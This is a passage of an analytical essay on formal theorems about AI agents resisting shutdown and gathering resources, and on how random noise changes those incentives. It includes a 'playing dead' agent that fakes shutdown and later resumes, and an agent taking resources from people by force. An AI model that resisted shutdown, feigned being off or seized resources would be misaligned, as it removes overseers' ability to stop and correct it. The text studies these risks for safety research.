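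((1 − γ)M + γhx)/(1 − γ + γh),

a weighted average of the best outcome and the accident. The agent stays on if this is greater than d. As γ approaches 1, nearly all the weight moves to x, and under average reward only x counts. Blackwell optimality gives the same result, since there is no longer a tie to break.

With independent uniform rewards, x is greater than d for half of all goals. For k = 3, the probability that staying on is best under average reward therefore falls from 3/4 to 1/2 for any positive h. At γ = 0.999 the probability falls gradually, to 0.727 for h = 0.0001, 0.625 for h = 0.001 and 0.523 for h = 0.01. So this kind of noise can remove the tendency to stay on if goals distinguish arbitrarily between accidents and shutdown, but only when accidents are likely within the agent's horizon.

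For a particular goal, whether the agent prefers to stay on can now also depend on h. Take M = 1, d = 0.5 and x = 0.4, so that an accident is only slightly worse than an orderly shutdown. At γ = 0.999, the agent stays on only if its average wait for an accident is longer than about 200 steps. At γ = 0.9999, this threshold rises to about 2,000 steps, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the permanent loss of 0.1 per step relative to the temporary gain of 0.5 per step.

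## Why survival withstands more noise than resource gathering

Refusing shutdown gives an agent many possible futures instead of one, while gathering resources usually adds only a few to the many it already has. Small random changes therefore rarely make survival the worse option for most goals, but they can easily do so for gathering resources. Formulas and figures without a named source are again calculations, not published findings.

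### Many outcomes against slightly fewer

Suppose we replace the fork's shutdown state with a second junction, so that one action leads to a region with k permanent outcomes and the other to a region with m, where m is smaller than k. The agent can choose freely within either region. The larger region might represent what a company's planning software can do with two factories, and the smaller one what it can do with one. If the outcomes' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, an agent maximising average reward prefers the larger region with probability k/(k + m), the same formula as when it could choose among several kinds of shutdown. The shutdown fork is the case m = 1. With four outcomes against three, the agent prefers the larger region for 4/7 of goals, or about 57 per cent.

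The preference is also weak. With uniform rewards, the best of three outcomes averages 0.75 per step and the best of four averages 0.80. At γ = 0.99, an agent would give up about 4.9 units of reward, on average, to enter the region with four outcomes instead of three, compared with 24.5 units to avoid shutdown in the fork with three outcomes. For 100 outcomes instead of 99, it would give up about 0.01 units, less than the reward from one ordinary step.

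Gathering also takes time. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of the paper that he and his colleagues later extended, compares a state that offers two permanent outcomes at once with a state that offers three after a one-step wait. With uniform rewards, the state with the wait has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. The same comparison for k outcomes after a wait against k − 1 at once gives the condition

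1 − γ < 2/(k(k − 1)).

The effective horizon must therefore be longer than k(k − 1)/2 steps, which is 3 steps for the third outcome and 4,950 for the hundredth. An agent gains less from each additional option, so one that already has many must be very patient for another to be worth a single step's delay.

### Results on larger sets of options

In the later version of that paper, Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. They also expected more complex environments to have stronger incentives, but they proved neither claim.

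The informal scaling law in *The More Power At Stake* answers part of the claim about complexity. Turner and Tadepalli proved a precise version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their result applies when the larger set of futures contains n copies of the smaller one and, for each copy, some relabelling swaps it with the smaller set and leaves the other copies as they are. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many goals strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. The proof uses the same kind of reward swaps as in the fork.

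Having more policies does not necessarily let an agent earn a higher average reward. An agent that can alternate between two states in a thousand patterns has a thousand policies, but none of them earns a higher average reward than staying in the better state.

The theorem is weak when the two sets are nearly the same size. Four outcomes contain only one separate copy of three, so it shows only that the four are optimal for at least as many goals as the three. Turner conjectured a fractional law that would give a stronger bound in such cases. If an agent can do n things while alive and m things when dead, with m no larger than n, then staying alive is optimal for at least n/(n + m) of each goal's permutations. In his example, a living agent has 51 possible outcomes and a dead one has two. Counting whole copies guarantees a share of at least 25/26, and the fractional law would guarantee at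 least 51/53. The law is easy to prove when every outcome is permanent and the agent can reach it with certainty, because the highest reward falls on each outcome equally often across a goal's permutations. Turner and Tadepalli still state it as a conjecture for cycles and random mixtures.

Their theorem covers agents that choose the best option, agents that pick an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, agents that pick at random among all outcomes above some threshold, and even agents that minimise their reward. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, another leads to a choice of two, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A reward minimiser takes the second action in four of the six arrangements, just as a maximiser does, because the worst outcome is as likely as the best to be among the two. These results all depend on exact copies,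 so irregular noise removes their guarantee too.

One of the paper's examples is a resource problem as lopsided as shutdown. The first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* contains a key, but a player who leaves the room can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet instead. If the reward depends only on a weight for each type of item in the final inventory, at least three times as many permutations of the weights favour leaving the room as favour staying, because leaving offers three types of item and staying offers one.

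### Noise in the larger region

Suppose the agent has full control in the region with three outcomes, but in the region with four it slips with probability ε to one of the outcomes that it didn't choose. With uniform rewards, the share of goals that favour the larger region is

4/7 × (1 − 3ε/2 + 5ε²/6 − ε³/6),

which reaches one half at ε = 0.0875. A slip probability of about 9 per cent is therefore enough to remove the majority. In the shutdown fork with three outcomes, the majority lasted until ε = 2/3, when the agent had no control left.

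Pairs of regions with the same share can tolerate very different amounts of noise, so the shares alone don't explain why survival withstands more noise, even though 3/4 is further above one half than 4/7 is.

| Outcomes in the larger region (k) | Outcomes in the smaller region (m) | Share that favours the larger region, no noise | Slip probability in the larger region that lowers the share to one half |
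|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.750 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.750 | 37% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.750 | 19% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.750 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.571 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 99 | 0.503 | 0.01% |

When the slip probability is small, the last column is roughly 1/m − 1/k, and for m = 1 the formula is exact. So the size of the smaller region matters even more than the ratio. An agent that turns down the larger region still gets the best of m outcomes, which averages m/(m + 1). With 100 outcomes in the smaller region, going elsewhere gains the agent less than 0.01 per step on average, and a slip probability of one in a hundred takes away about half of that. If the smaller region has three outcomes, no majority remains above a slip probability of about 41 per cent, however many outcomes the larger region has.

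*The More Power At Stake* notes that, under the scaling law, the tendency is equally strong whether dying leaves one option and living leaves n, or dying leaves two and living leaves 2n. This is true of the count of goals without noise, but the first two rows of the table show that the amount of noise the majority can withstand differs between the two cases.

Noise that affects both regions equally weakens the incentive much less. If the slip probability is 10 per cent in both the region with four outcomes and the region with three, about 57 per cent of goals still favour the larger region, almost the same as before. An error-prone agent with few resources doesn't necessarily have a reason to avoid gaining more, since it would make errors either way. The danger to the incentive comes from noise that increases as the agent gains resources, for instance if a second factory makes both factories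 harder to run.

### When gathering fails

An agent that acquires resources often keeps its old options. Suppose it can already reach *a* permanent outcomes, and gathering resources would add *b* more. If gathering has no downside and always works, it is strictly better for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of goals and makes no difference for the rest.

Now suppose the attempt fails with probability ρ (rho). If failure leaves the agent with its old options, nothing changes in the comparison, just as with slips into shutdown. But if failure leaves it in a permanent worthless state, then with uniform rewards the share of goals that strictly favour gathering is

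(1 − ρ)ᵃ × b/(a + b),

and every other goal strictly favours leaving the resources alone. With three old outcomes and one new one, 25 per cent of goals favour gathering without noise and none oppose it. At ρ = 0.01, 24 per cent favour it and 76 per cent oppose it. Most of the opponents would give up very little to avoid the attempt, since they risk only a hundredth of what they have.

The exponent in the formula is the number of options the agent already has. Adding nine outcomes to three gives a noise-free share of 3/4, which falls to one half at a failure rate of 12.6 per cent. Adding three outcomes to one also gives 3/4, but this share falls to one half only when the failure rate reaches a third. The more options an agent already has, the less it gains by gathering resources and the more it loses if the attempt fails. An agent facing shutdown has little to lose from a failed attempt to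 survive, because it will certainly be shut down if it doesn't try.

### A model of resources without chance

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model shows which parts of the argument for gathering resources depend on certainty. Thorstad groups it with the symmetry theorems as a "power-seeking theorem", but its proofs compare the value of plans rather than relabeling states or counting goals.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Resources can be energy or matter, but also technology, since a machine makes new actions possible. Each region's final state determines one number, and the agent's utility is the sum of these numbers.

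A "cheap lunch" is a sequence of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and, at some point, produces more. The paper's example, a solar panel, fits this definition only if we treat building the panel and recovering the resources spent on it as one action, because every action must return what it used. The paper proves three theorems about an agent that could have a cheap lunch in some region using only resources that its plans elsewhere don't use.

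1. If the agent doesn't care about the region's state, at least one optimal strategy gathers resources there.
2. If those resources also allow a strictly better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every optimal strategy gathers them.
3. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region's state.

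The first theorem is about a tie, so any risk attached to gathering can overturn it. The other two have a margin. Let g be the gain elsewhere, let L be the most that the agent could lose in the region, and suppose noise changes the expected utility of every plan by at most δ. Every optimal strategy still gathers if

g > L + 2δ.

Irregular noise is no worse here than regular noise, because the proof doesn't depend on probabilities matching. But δ can be large. A plan of 1,000 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, goes wrong about 9.5 per cent of the time. If a mistake can lower utility by the whole possible range, the gain must be more than 19 per cent of that range for this inequality to guarantee anything.

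Noise can also violate the theorems' assumptions. In the model, a plan that is feasible at the start stays feasible. If a harvest can fail, the agent may run out of the resources it needs partway through its plan. Cheap lunches also become risky, because a panel may not last long enough to return the resources spent on it. In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so gathering in one region can't cause an accident in another. If it could, an agent indifferent to a region could still have a reason to leave it alone.

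Benson-Tilsen and Soares's framework is also limited because it places the agent outside the universe, so gathering resources can't normally kill the agent. They say the framework can represent death "only crudely", for example by a rule that removes all the agent's effective actions once certain regions enter certain states. Comparing survival with gathering requires a model in which the agent can both die and lose resources.

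The Bit Universe, a worked example, shows how little some noise matters. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, with a different weight for each region. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits in that region, or all but one.

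Suppose that burning a bit yields energy only with probability p. The agent still burns the region it doesn't care about, however small p is, because it loses nothing if the attempt fails. The noise matters when the agent would burn a 1 that it values. Without noise, it does so whenever the energy would create a 1 with a higher weight, but with noise, p times the higher weight must be greater than the lower one. If the weights are independent and uniform and the energy could go to a 0 in any of n regions, the agent burns the valued bit for a share pn/(n + 1) of goals. With p = 0.9 and n = 3, that is 0.675, compared with 0.75 without noise. Gathering is again as lopsided as survival here, because the agent weighs a single loss against the best of several uses.

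Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to predict that a powerful agent would trade with people only as long as trade yielded more than taking what it wanted by force. In a world without chance, the outcome of force is certain, so the prediction depends on comparing two gains. Suppose trade yields 6 units and force yields 10 when it succeeds. If force has a one in ten chance of failing, and failure loses the agent 40 units, then the expected yield of force is 5 and the agent trades.

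In reply to the suggestion that machines would leave people alone, they point to the energy within reach on Earth, which they put at about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre per day, plus about 10⁸ joules stored in living matter on an average square metre of land. If the surplus is that large compared with what it takes to collect it, small noise won't remove the incentive to gather it. But this argument depends on the size of g on Earth, which the theorems can't establish.

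### A floor under survival

Survival has a protection that gathering lacks. Suppose shutdown is a single permanent state and every state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let W be the highest average reward that the agent can get by staying on, counting only the time it spends outside shutdown. Slips into shutdown don't affect the choice, so the agent prefers to stay on when W is greater than d. Because d is uniform and independent of W, it follows as in the original fork that

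probability of staying on = average of W over all goals.

This average can't be less than one half. If an agent chose a policy without looking at its reward function, its reward would average one half, because every state's reward does. The optimal policy does at least as well for every goal.

The argument doesn't depend on symmetry, the number of outcomes or the size of the noise. It would hold even if every policy that stays on led to a different irregular mixture of thousands of states. Under average reward, it does require that a running agent has some policy that isn't certain to end in shutdown, since otherwise the two actions tie. At discount rates below 1, it requires only that staying on isn't certain to lead to shutdown immediately, and the floor holds with discounted averages in place of long-run ones.

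A choice between two regions has no such floor. If an agent loses all control in a region with four outcomes but keeps it in a region with three, the larger region is better only when the average of its four rewards exceeds the best of the other three. With uniform rewards, that happens for 5/32 of goals, or about 16 per cent. With 12 outcomes against four, losing control in the larger region cuts the share from 75 per cent to about 7 per cent. Shutdown offers the agent no choice, so at worst, a running agent with no control compares the average of several rewards with a single reward.

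The floor also holds for non-uniform rewards, as long as they are independent and drawn from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. An average of several such rewards exceeds a separate single reward exactly half the time, and an agent with some control can only raise that probability. Without uniform rewards, however, the probability of staying on no longer equals the average of W.

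### Where the floor gives way

The floor fails if the agent can choose among many ways of being off, or if noise sends it to a state that is known in advance to be bad, because then the states don't all have the same distribution of rewards. It can also fail when the distributions are the same. Turner found in 2019 that the shape of the distribution matters. In one of his small examples, each of two actions is optimal for half of all goals when rewards are uniform. If the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x, one action becomes optimal for up to 54 per cent of goals, depending on the discount rate.

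A more skewed distribution can reverse the preference for survival. Suppose the chance that a state's reward is below x is x⁹. Most rewards are then close to 1, a few are much lower, and the mean is 0.9. Suppose also that an agent that stays on ends up in one of a large number of states at random, with no control over which. Staying on is then worth about 0.9 for almost every goal. The chance that shutdown is worth less than 0.9 is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so shutdown is better for about 61 per cent of goals, although its average reward is no higher than that of any other state.

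An agent that keeps running is exposed to all the bad states, while one that shuts down usually avoids them. The effect reverses when most states are nearly worthless and a few are very good. If the mean is 0.1, the same lottery is then better than shutdown for 61 per cent of goals.

Moderate control is enough to restore the majority for staying on. Suppose the agent has a very large number of outcomes and slips to a random one with probability ε. Its best outcome is worth nearly 1 and the others average 0.9, so staying on is worth about 1 − 0.1ε and is better than shutdown with probability (1 − 0.1ε)⁹. This probability is 0.91 at ε = 0.1 and doesn't fall to one half until ε is about 0.74, so the majority survives a lot of noise but disappears before the agent has lost all control.

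Even without control, the skewed lottery doesn't produce an overall incentive to shut down. The 39 per cent of goals that favour staying on gain an average of 0.090 per step from staying on, the 61 per cent that favour shutdown gain an average of 0.057 per step from shutting down, and the totals cancel exactly. The lack of an overall incentive to shut down follows from a weaker floor, which holds for any distribution that gives every state the same mean reward. On average, a policy chosen without looking at the goal is worth as much as shutdown, and the optimal policy is worth at least as much as that policy. So the one-off amount of reward worth giving up to stay on, averaged over goals, is never negative, whatever the noise.

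## Whether an agent that accepts shutdown keeps accepting it

So far we have mostly asked whether noise would stop agents from wanting to stay on. Designers usually have the opposite worry, that an agent that shuts down as intended during testing might not do so in a slightly different environment. Thorstad divides the writing on shutdown into a "risk strand", which treats the problem as a reason to expect catastrophe, and an "alignment strand", which looks for ways to make agents shut down when they should. The designers' worry belongs to the alignment strand.

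Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) give the main mathematical answer in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. Their results are compatible with the symmetry theorems, which allow some goals to favour shutdown (one in k + 1 in the shutdown fork). They start with an agent that shuts down, for whatever reason, and change its environment slightly. One such agent, taken from earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, gets a negative reward everywhere except in the shutdown state, where it gets zero. It shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. The results also cover agents that do some work before shutting down.

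As before, formulas and figures without a named source are calculations, not published findings.

### Measuring how similar two environments are

To say that two environments are similar, we need a distance between them. The usual starting point is bisimulation, an exact equivalence between states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states.

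This has the same weakness as the symmetry theorems. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates, so a tiny correction can make two equivalent states inequivalent. They replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that changes smoothly with the probabilities. With the weights that Gunter and colleagues use in their main example, it is

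distance(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions, of (1 − γ) × (difference in reward) + γ × (transport cost).

The transport cost measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far, to turn the first set of next-state probabilities into the second. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states, and the transport cost is the smallest total that completes the change. The distances are therefore defined in terms of themselves, but for γ below 1 exactly one set of distances satisfies the definition.

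For example, suppose two states give no reward themselves. The first leads with probability 0.90 to a permanent state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the second leads there with probability 0.89. Otherwise, both lead to a permanent state that gives no reward. The two permanent states are a distance of 1 apart because their rewards differ by 1 at every step. Turning one set of probabilities into the other requires moving 0.01 of probability across that distance, so at γ = 0.99 the two starting states are 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0099 apart, although they aren't bisimilar.

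If the distance between two states is small, the maximum reward an agent can collect from each is similar. With these weights, the two maximums differ by at most the distance divided by 1 − γ. In the example, this bound is 0.99 units, which equals the actual difference.

Gunter and colleagues apply the same formula to states in two different environments, following earlier work on transferring policies. They measure how far each state in either environment is from the nearest state in the other, and take the largest of these distances as the distance between the environments. The two environments don't need the same number of states, so a change may split one state into several. But the calculation is slow. For two environments with 1,000 states each, their worst-case formula gives more than 10¹⁵ operations per action in each round of the calculation. If nothing is random, this drops to about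 a million.

### Safety as a time limit

Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. They call a policy ε-optimal if its total reward from every state is less than ε below the best possible. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. This definition covers every policy a very capable agent might plausibly follow, so it doesn't matter which of them training produces.

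The shutdown fork is never (N, ε)-safe, because an agent that starts in one of its permanent outcomes can't reach shutdown. A simpler machine avoids this problem. It has one running state, with a reward of 0.25, and a permanent shutdown state, with a reward of 0.75. At each step in the running state, it can work, which keeps it running, or stop. The best policy stops at once, but a policy that stops with a high enough probability at each step is nearly as good. The table shows the slowest that an ε-optimal policy can stop at γ = 0.99.

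| Permitted loss (ε) | Longest average time to shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 steps |
| 10 | 26 steps |
| 49 | 9,801 steps |
| more than 49.5 | never |

The machine is therefore (4, 1)-safe. The limit of 49.5 is the total reward the agent loses by never shutting down. For any larger ε, the policy that never shuts down is ε-optimal, so the environment is not safe in this sense.

### The stability theorem

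Theorem 5.7 of the paper concerns an environment that is (N, ε)-safe. It states that there is some positive number δ, which depends on the environment, such that a changed environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if

1. its distance from the original is less than δ, and
2. every unsafe state in it is more than √δ away from every safe state.

The paper calls the second condition isolation. The loss of safety can also be smaller than one step and half of ε, if δ is small enough.

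The proof first merges all states at distance zero, which doesn't alter the longest time to shutdown. It then takes δ small enough that each state of the changed environment has exactly one close counterpart in the original. A policy that is within ε/2 of optimal in the changed environment is within ε of optimal when we copy it back to the original, where it therefore shuts down within N steps on average. The proof must also show that the change in the dynamics can't delay shutdown much. If different states are more than √δ apart, and the probability moved times the distance it moves adds up to at most about δ, then at most about √δ of probability can have moved between states. Without a gap between the states, a large amount of probability could move while that total stayed close to zero.

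If the two-state machine's attempt to stop fails one time in a hundred, the distance between the old and new environments is about 0.005. The running state is 0.5 from shutdown, far more than the square root of that distance, which is about 0.07. Policies within 0.5 units of optimal now take at most 2.03 steps on average, up from 2.02, so the noise makes almost no difference.

However, the theorem gives no formula for δ, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. An agent that shuts down with probability 0.5 at each step takes two steps on average, and that probability would have to fall to 1/3 to add another step. For an agent that shuts down with probability 0.001 at each step, and so takes 1,000 steps on average, a drop of 0.000001 is enough. Since the proof lets probabilities change by about √δ, δ would have to be around 10⁻¹² to limit the slower agent's delay to one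 step.

The proof also requires δ to be less than half the smallest distance between any two states that aren't bisimilar. In the two-state machine, the distance between running and shutdown is the difference between their rewards. If the agent got 0.26 for shutdown and 0.25 for working, δ would have to be below 0.005. A weak preference for shutdown therefore allows only a little noise, just as a weak preference for staying on did.

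### Playing dead

To show that isolation is necessary, Gunter and colleagues describe a change that leaves the environment almost the same but stops the agent from ever truly shutting down. They add a state that is almost identical to shutdown. One action there gives the agent a tiny reward δ and, with probability δ, moves it to an ordinary state where it can earn more. They then redirect every transition into shutdown to this new state. The new state's distance from true shutdown is at most δ/(1 − γ + γδ), which approaches zero as δ does. But the agent now repeatedly stays in the new state for a long time, leaves it, and eventually returns.

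The paper calls this "playing dead" and compares it to digital organisms that did something similar in simulated evolution experiments. It also calls the behaviour deceptive, because the agent acts as it did in the original environment until it wakes up. That word is too strong, since the model has no observer to deceive and the agent waits only because the exit rarely opens.

According to the theorem about this example, nearly optimal policies never reach true shutdown. But no policy does, because the redirection removed every route to it. The example shows that an undetectably small change can stop an off switch from working, not that an agent with a working off switch would choose a fake one.

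We can test that with another machine. It does a job for a reward of 1 and then presses one of two buttons. In the original environment, both buttons lead to permanent shutdown, with a reward of 0, so every policy shuts down after one step. In the changed environment, button A still leads to shutdown, but button B leads to a sleep state, also with a reward of 0. From there, the machine can try to get back to the job, and it succeeds with probability h at each step. If h is 0.0001, the two environments are about 0.0001 apart.

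The optimal agent always presses B, so it never shuts down. If it isn't patient, it prefers B only very weakly, as the following table shows for h = 1/10,000.

| Discount rate (γ) | Effective horizon | One-off cost worth paying to sleep instead of shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 1.0 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 steps | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, policies that press A lose so little that they are nearly optimal too. Some nearly optimal agents therefore shut down and others never do. Under the paper's definition, an environment is safe only if all nearly optimal agents shut down, so the changed environment is unsafe.

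In the original environment the two buttons were exactly equal in value, and the noise broke the tie. Noise also broke a tie in the orbit that reversed under small slips. A clear margin in favor of A would have prevented the change here. If pressing A gave an extra 0.02 units, the agent with γ = 0.99 would press A, but the one with γ = 0.9999 would still press B. In Gunter and colleagues' own example, no reward can help because the agent has no real off switch left to press.

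The isolation condition excludes both examples. The sleep state is 0.0001 from shutdown, but the theorem requires a gap of at least 0.01. Making the exit rarer doesn't satisfy the condition, because the actual gap shrinks in proportion to h, while the required gap shrinks only in proportion to the square root of h.

However, the formal condition compares unsafe states only with the safe states of the changed environment. If a leaky copy replaced the shutdown state, the changed environment would have no safe states, and the condition would hold automatically even though the agent could never shut down. The paper's informal version avoids this because it forbids any unsafe state that closely resembles a safe one, which has to include the safe states of the original environment.

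Isolation is also hard to check by watching the machine, because a short record can't show that shutdown is permanent. Inspecting the mechanism that keeps the machine off will probably reveal more than waiting.

### Agents whose behaviour is fixed

The stability theorem assumes that we know the reward function and that the agent comes close to maximising it. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, so Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for a fixed policy that doesn't need to be good at anything.

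In this setup, the language model is the policy, and its actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that it can produce next. Each state combines an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the current text inside the language model, with facts about the world that aren't available to the language model. A change to the environment can alter the transition probabilities or shift the embeddings, as when a user words a request slightly differently. The result requires that a small shift in the embedding cause only a limited change in the probability of each token.

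Safety now means the probability that the agent ever reaches a safe state. Theorem 6.5 shows that this probability is lower semicontinuous, so a tiny change to the environment may raise it sharply but can lower it only slightly. The abstract attributes this property to the probability of *not* shutting down, but the theorem and its proof concern the probability of shutting down.

The theorem also limits how fast safety can fall. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions among the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. It is close to 1 if the agent tends to stay among those states for a long time. For small enough changes, the fall in safety per unit of change is less than

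(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

Suppose a machine shuts down with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise keeps running, so it is certain to shut down eventually. If we add a probability τ per step that it enters a state where it runs forever, the probability that it ever shuts down becomes 0.01/(0.01 + τ), which is 0.99 when τ is one in 10,000. Here λ is 0.99, so the limit on the rate is 10,100. The paper measures the change by adding up the absolute changes in all the probabilities, which gives 2τ. The theorem therefore guarantees a fall of no more than one percentage point only when τ is below about one in two million, which is roughly 200 times stricter than necessary.

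For a real language model the guarantee would be far weaker, because the paper's measure multiplies any shift in the embeddings by the number of states. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice. They add that a more capable model can better distinguish testing from deployment, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart. Safety in the original setting is easier to estimate than the distance between environments, because an experimenter can run the model many times in a sandbox and count how often it shuts down, without listing the states.

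### Shutting down eventually

Both results count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down. Gunter and colleagues show that any environment can meet this standard, whatever the agent's goal, if every action is given a 1/N chance of leading straight to shutdown. Every policy then shuts down within N steps on average, so the environment is (N, ε)-safe for every ε. If N is a million and the machine takes one step per second, the change is tiny and the average wait is about 12 days. In the fixed-policy model, the same change can raise the probability of shutdown from 0 to 1. Gunter and colleagues remark that nobody would accept this as a solution to the problem. The agent's preferences are the same as before.

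An agent can also resist for a while and then shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) notes that even an agent that seeks shutdown may gather power while it is unable to switch itself off, possibly in order to do so. The paper proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down and arranging its surroundings so that any dangerous capability would first give it access to the off switch. Whether this works depends on the order in which the agent gains its capabilities, which an average time to shutdown doesn't show.

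Gunter and colleagues point to a stricter standard, Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability. It requires the agent to always shut down when asked, to make sure people ask whenever continuing to run would do harm on average, and to never cause harm by shutting down. The stability theorems cover the last requirement if we count only harmless shutdowns as safe states. They don't cover the first two, and the paper leaves open whether those are stable under small changes.

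The time limit N is still useful when it is short. An environment that is (4, 1)-safe leaves the agent little time to resist shutdown, and by the theorem the limit stays at five steps if the change to the environment is small enough.

### Better distances, and what they leave out

No later work seems to have extended the shutdown theorem, but researchers have further developed the distances it relies on. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, study a distance of the same form, larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). They write that earlier versions that compare two environments lacked proofs of basic properties such as the triangle inequality, although Gunter and colleagues had included such proofs in an appendix.

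One of their published results is equivalent to the earlier general bound on noise. Suppose two environments have the same states and the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, and their transition probabilities differ by at most τ in total variation. Then each state is at most γτ/(1 − γ)² from its counterpart, and its optimal value changes by no more than that.

*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), a longer version of the work, gives an upper limit on how much reward a policy can lose when it is moved to a similar environment. At γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 200 times the distance between the environments plus 199 times the reward the policy already lost in the original. For an optimal policy in an environment with the same states, this limit guarantees something only if τ is below about 1 in 20,000.

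Even a perfect bound of this kind would not guarantee shutdown. In the machine with two buttons, the policy that presses A and the policy that presses B both collect almost the maximum reward, but one shuts down for good and the other never does. An agent gets similar amounts of reward in similar environments, but this doesn't determine whether it ends up in a particular state unless that state is isolated, meaning that it stands clearly apart from the others.

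These distances also depend on discounting. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) extends them to the undiscounted case (γ = 1) by treating the distance between two states as the value of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher answers with the most similar action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play continues from one of these pairs. If two permanent states have different rewards, the challenger collects the same difference forever, so the distance is infinite.

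Zurek and colleagues also construct one-directional distances that stay finite in "weakly communicating" environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it is bound to leave for good. An environment that offers a choice between running forever and permanent shutdown is not weakly communicating, but it becomes so if a shut-down agent has any chance of restarting. So at γ = 1, it again matters whether shutdown is exactly permanent.

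### The same exit, seen from both sides

A small chance of leaving shutdown both helps and hurts the operator. An agent that wants to stay on loses less reward by being switched off, and in the restart version of the fork, an agent maximizing average reward had no reason left to resist. But if an agent already accepts shutdown, the same small chance can make a permanent stop temporary. An operator who adds an automatic restart to make agents more cooperative therefore gives up the guarantee that they stay off.

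Exits of this sort also cause trouble for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build agents that compare only histories of equal length, so that they wouldn't give up anything to make their own history longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that such an agent treats even a very small probability of persisting through a shutdown command as a certainty. It could then plan for a future that it will almost certainly not have. An agent that maximises discounted reward at least weighs that future by its probability, so the machine with two buttons would give up only 0.01 units for its one chance in 10,000.

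## How to test the question by computation

We can solve the shutdown fork on paper, but we need a short program for an environment with dozens of states and different odds in each. The program starts with an environment whose answer without noise we already know and slightly changes its transition probabilities. It then draws many reward functions, finds the optimal policy for each, and counts how many reward functions still favour staying on. As before, figures without a named source are calculations, not published findings.

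### Three environments and a control

The first environment is the fork with three outcomes, which has six states. Without noise, staying on is optimal under average reward for 3/4 of goals.

The second is a robot on a three-by-three grid. At the start, the robot either accepts shutdown or enters the grid at its centre. Once on the grid, it can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell at each step. It can settle in any of the nine cells, and no route through several cells has a higher average reward than the best single cell. Staying on is therefore optimal for 9/10 of goals.

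The third is a small Pac-Man game on a ring of eight cells. The player steps left, steps right or waits, and then the ghost steps left or right with equal probability. If they meet, the game enters a single blank "game over" state. The ghost starts immediately to the player's left, so moving left on the first turn always kills the player. There are 56 ways to place the two in different cells, so the game has 57 states including "game over". The player can always escape by stepping away from the ghost. But as in the full game with a random ghost, no relabelling can match survival with death.

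We can check the code by freezing the ghost. The player can then settle in any of the seven other cells, and avoiding death is optimal for 7/8 of goals. When the ghost moves, we know only that this share is at least one half if rewards are independent and uniform.

The program also needs a test case in which noise does remove the tendency, such as the choice between a region with four outcomes and a region with three. If only the larger region is noisy, its majority disappears at a slip probability of 0.0875. If the program can't find this crossing point, its results aren't reliable evidence that the incentive to avoid shutdown has survived.

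### Adding the noise

Each state and action has a row of probabilities for the next state. To perturb a row, compute

new row = (1 − ε) × old row + ε × random row.

The random row can come from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard way to draw a list of probabilities that add up to 1. When all its parameters equal 1, every such list is equally likely. Each row gets its own draw, so the noise is irregular. No row changes by more than ε in total variation, so the earlier bounds apply with τ = ε. This ε differs slightly from a slip probability, because some of the random row's probability goes to the state the agent was aiming for.

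We also have to decide which states the random row may include. We can perturb every transition probability, including the zeros, or only those of transitions that were already possible. Christ and Yannakakis (2023) faced the same choice in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, a study of how slow a standard solver can be on slightly perturbed problems. They prefer the second option because the first lets every state reach every other. If the agent's task is to reach a target, every policy then succeeds with probability 1, so the probability of success no longer distinguishes one policy from another.

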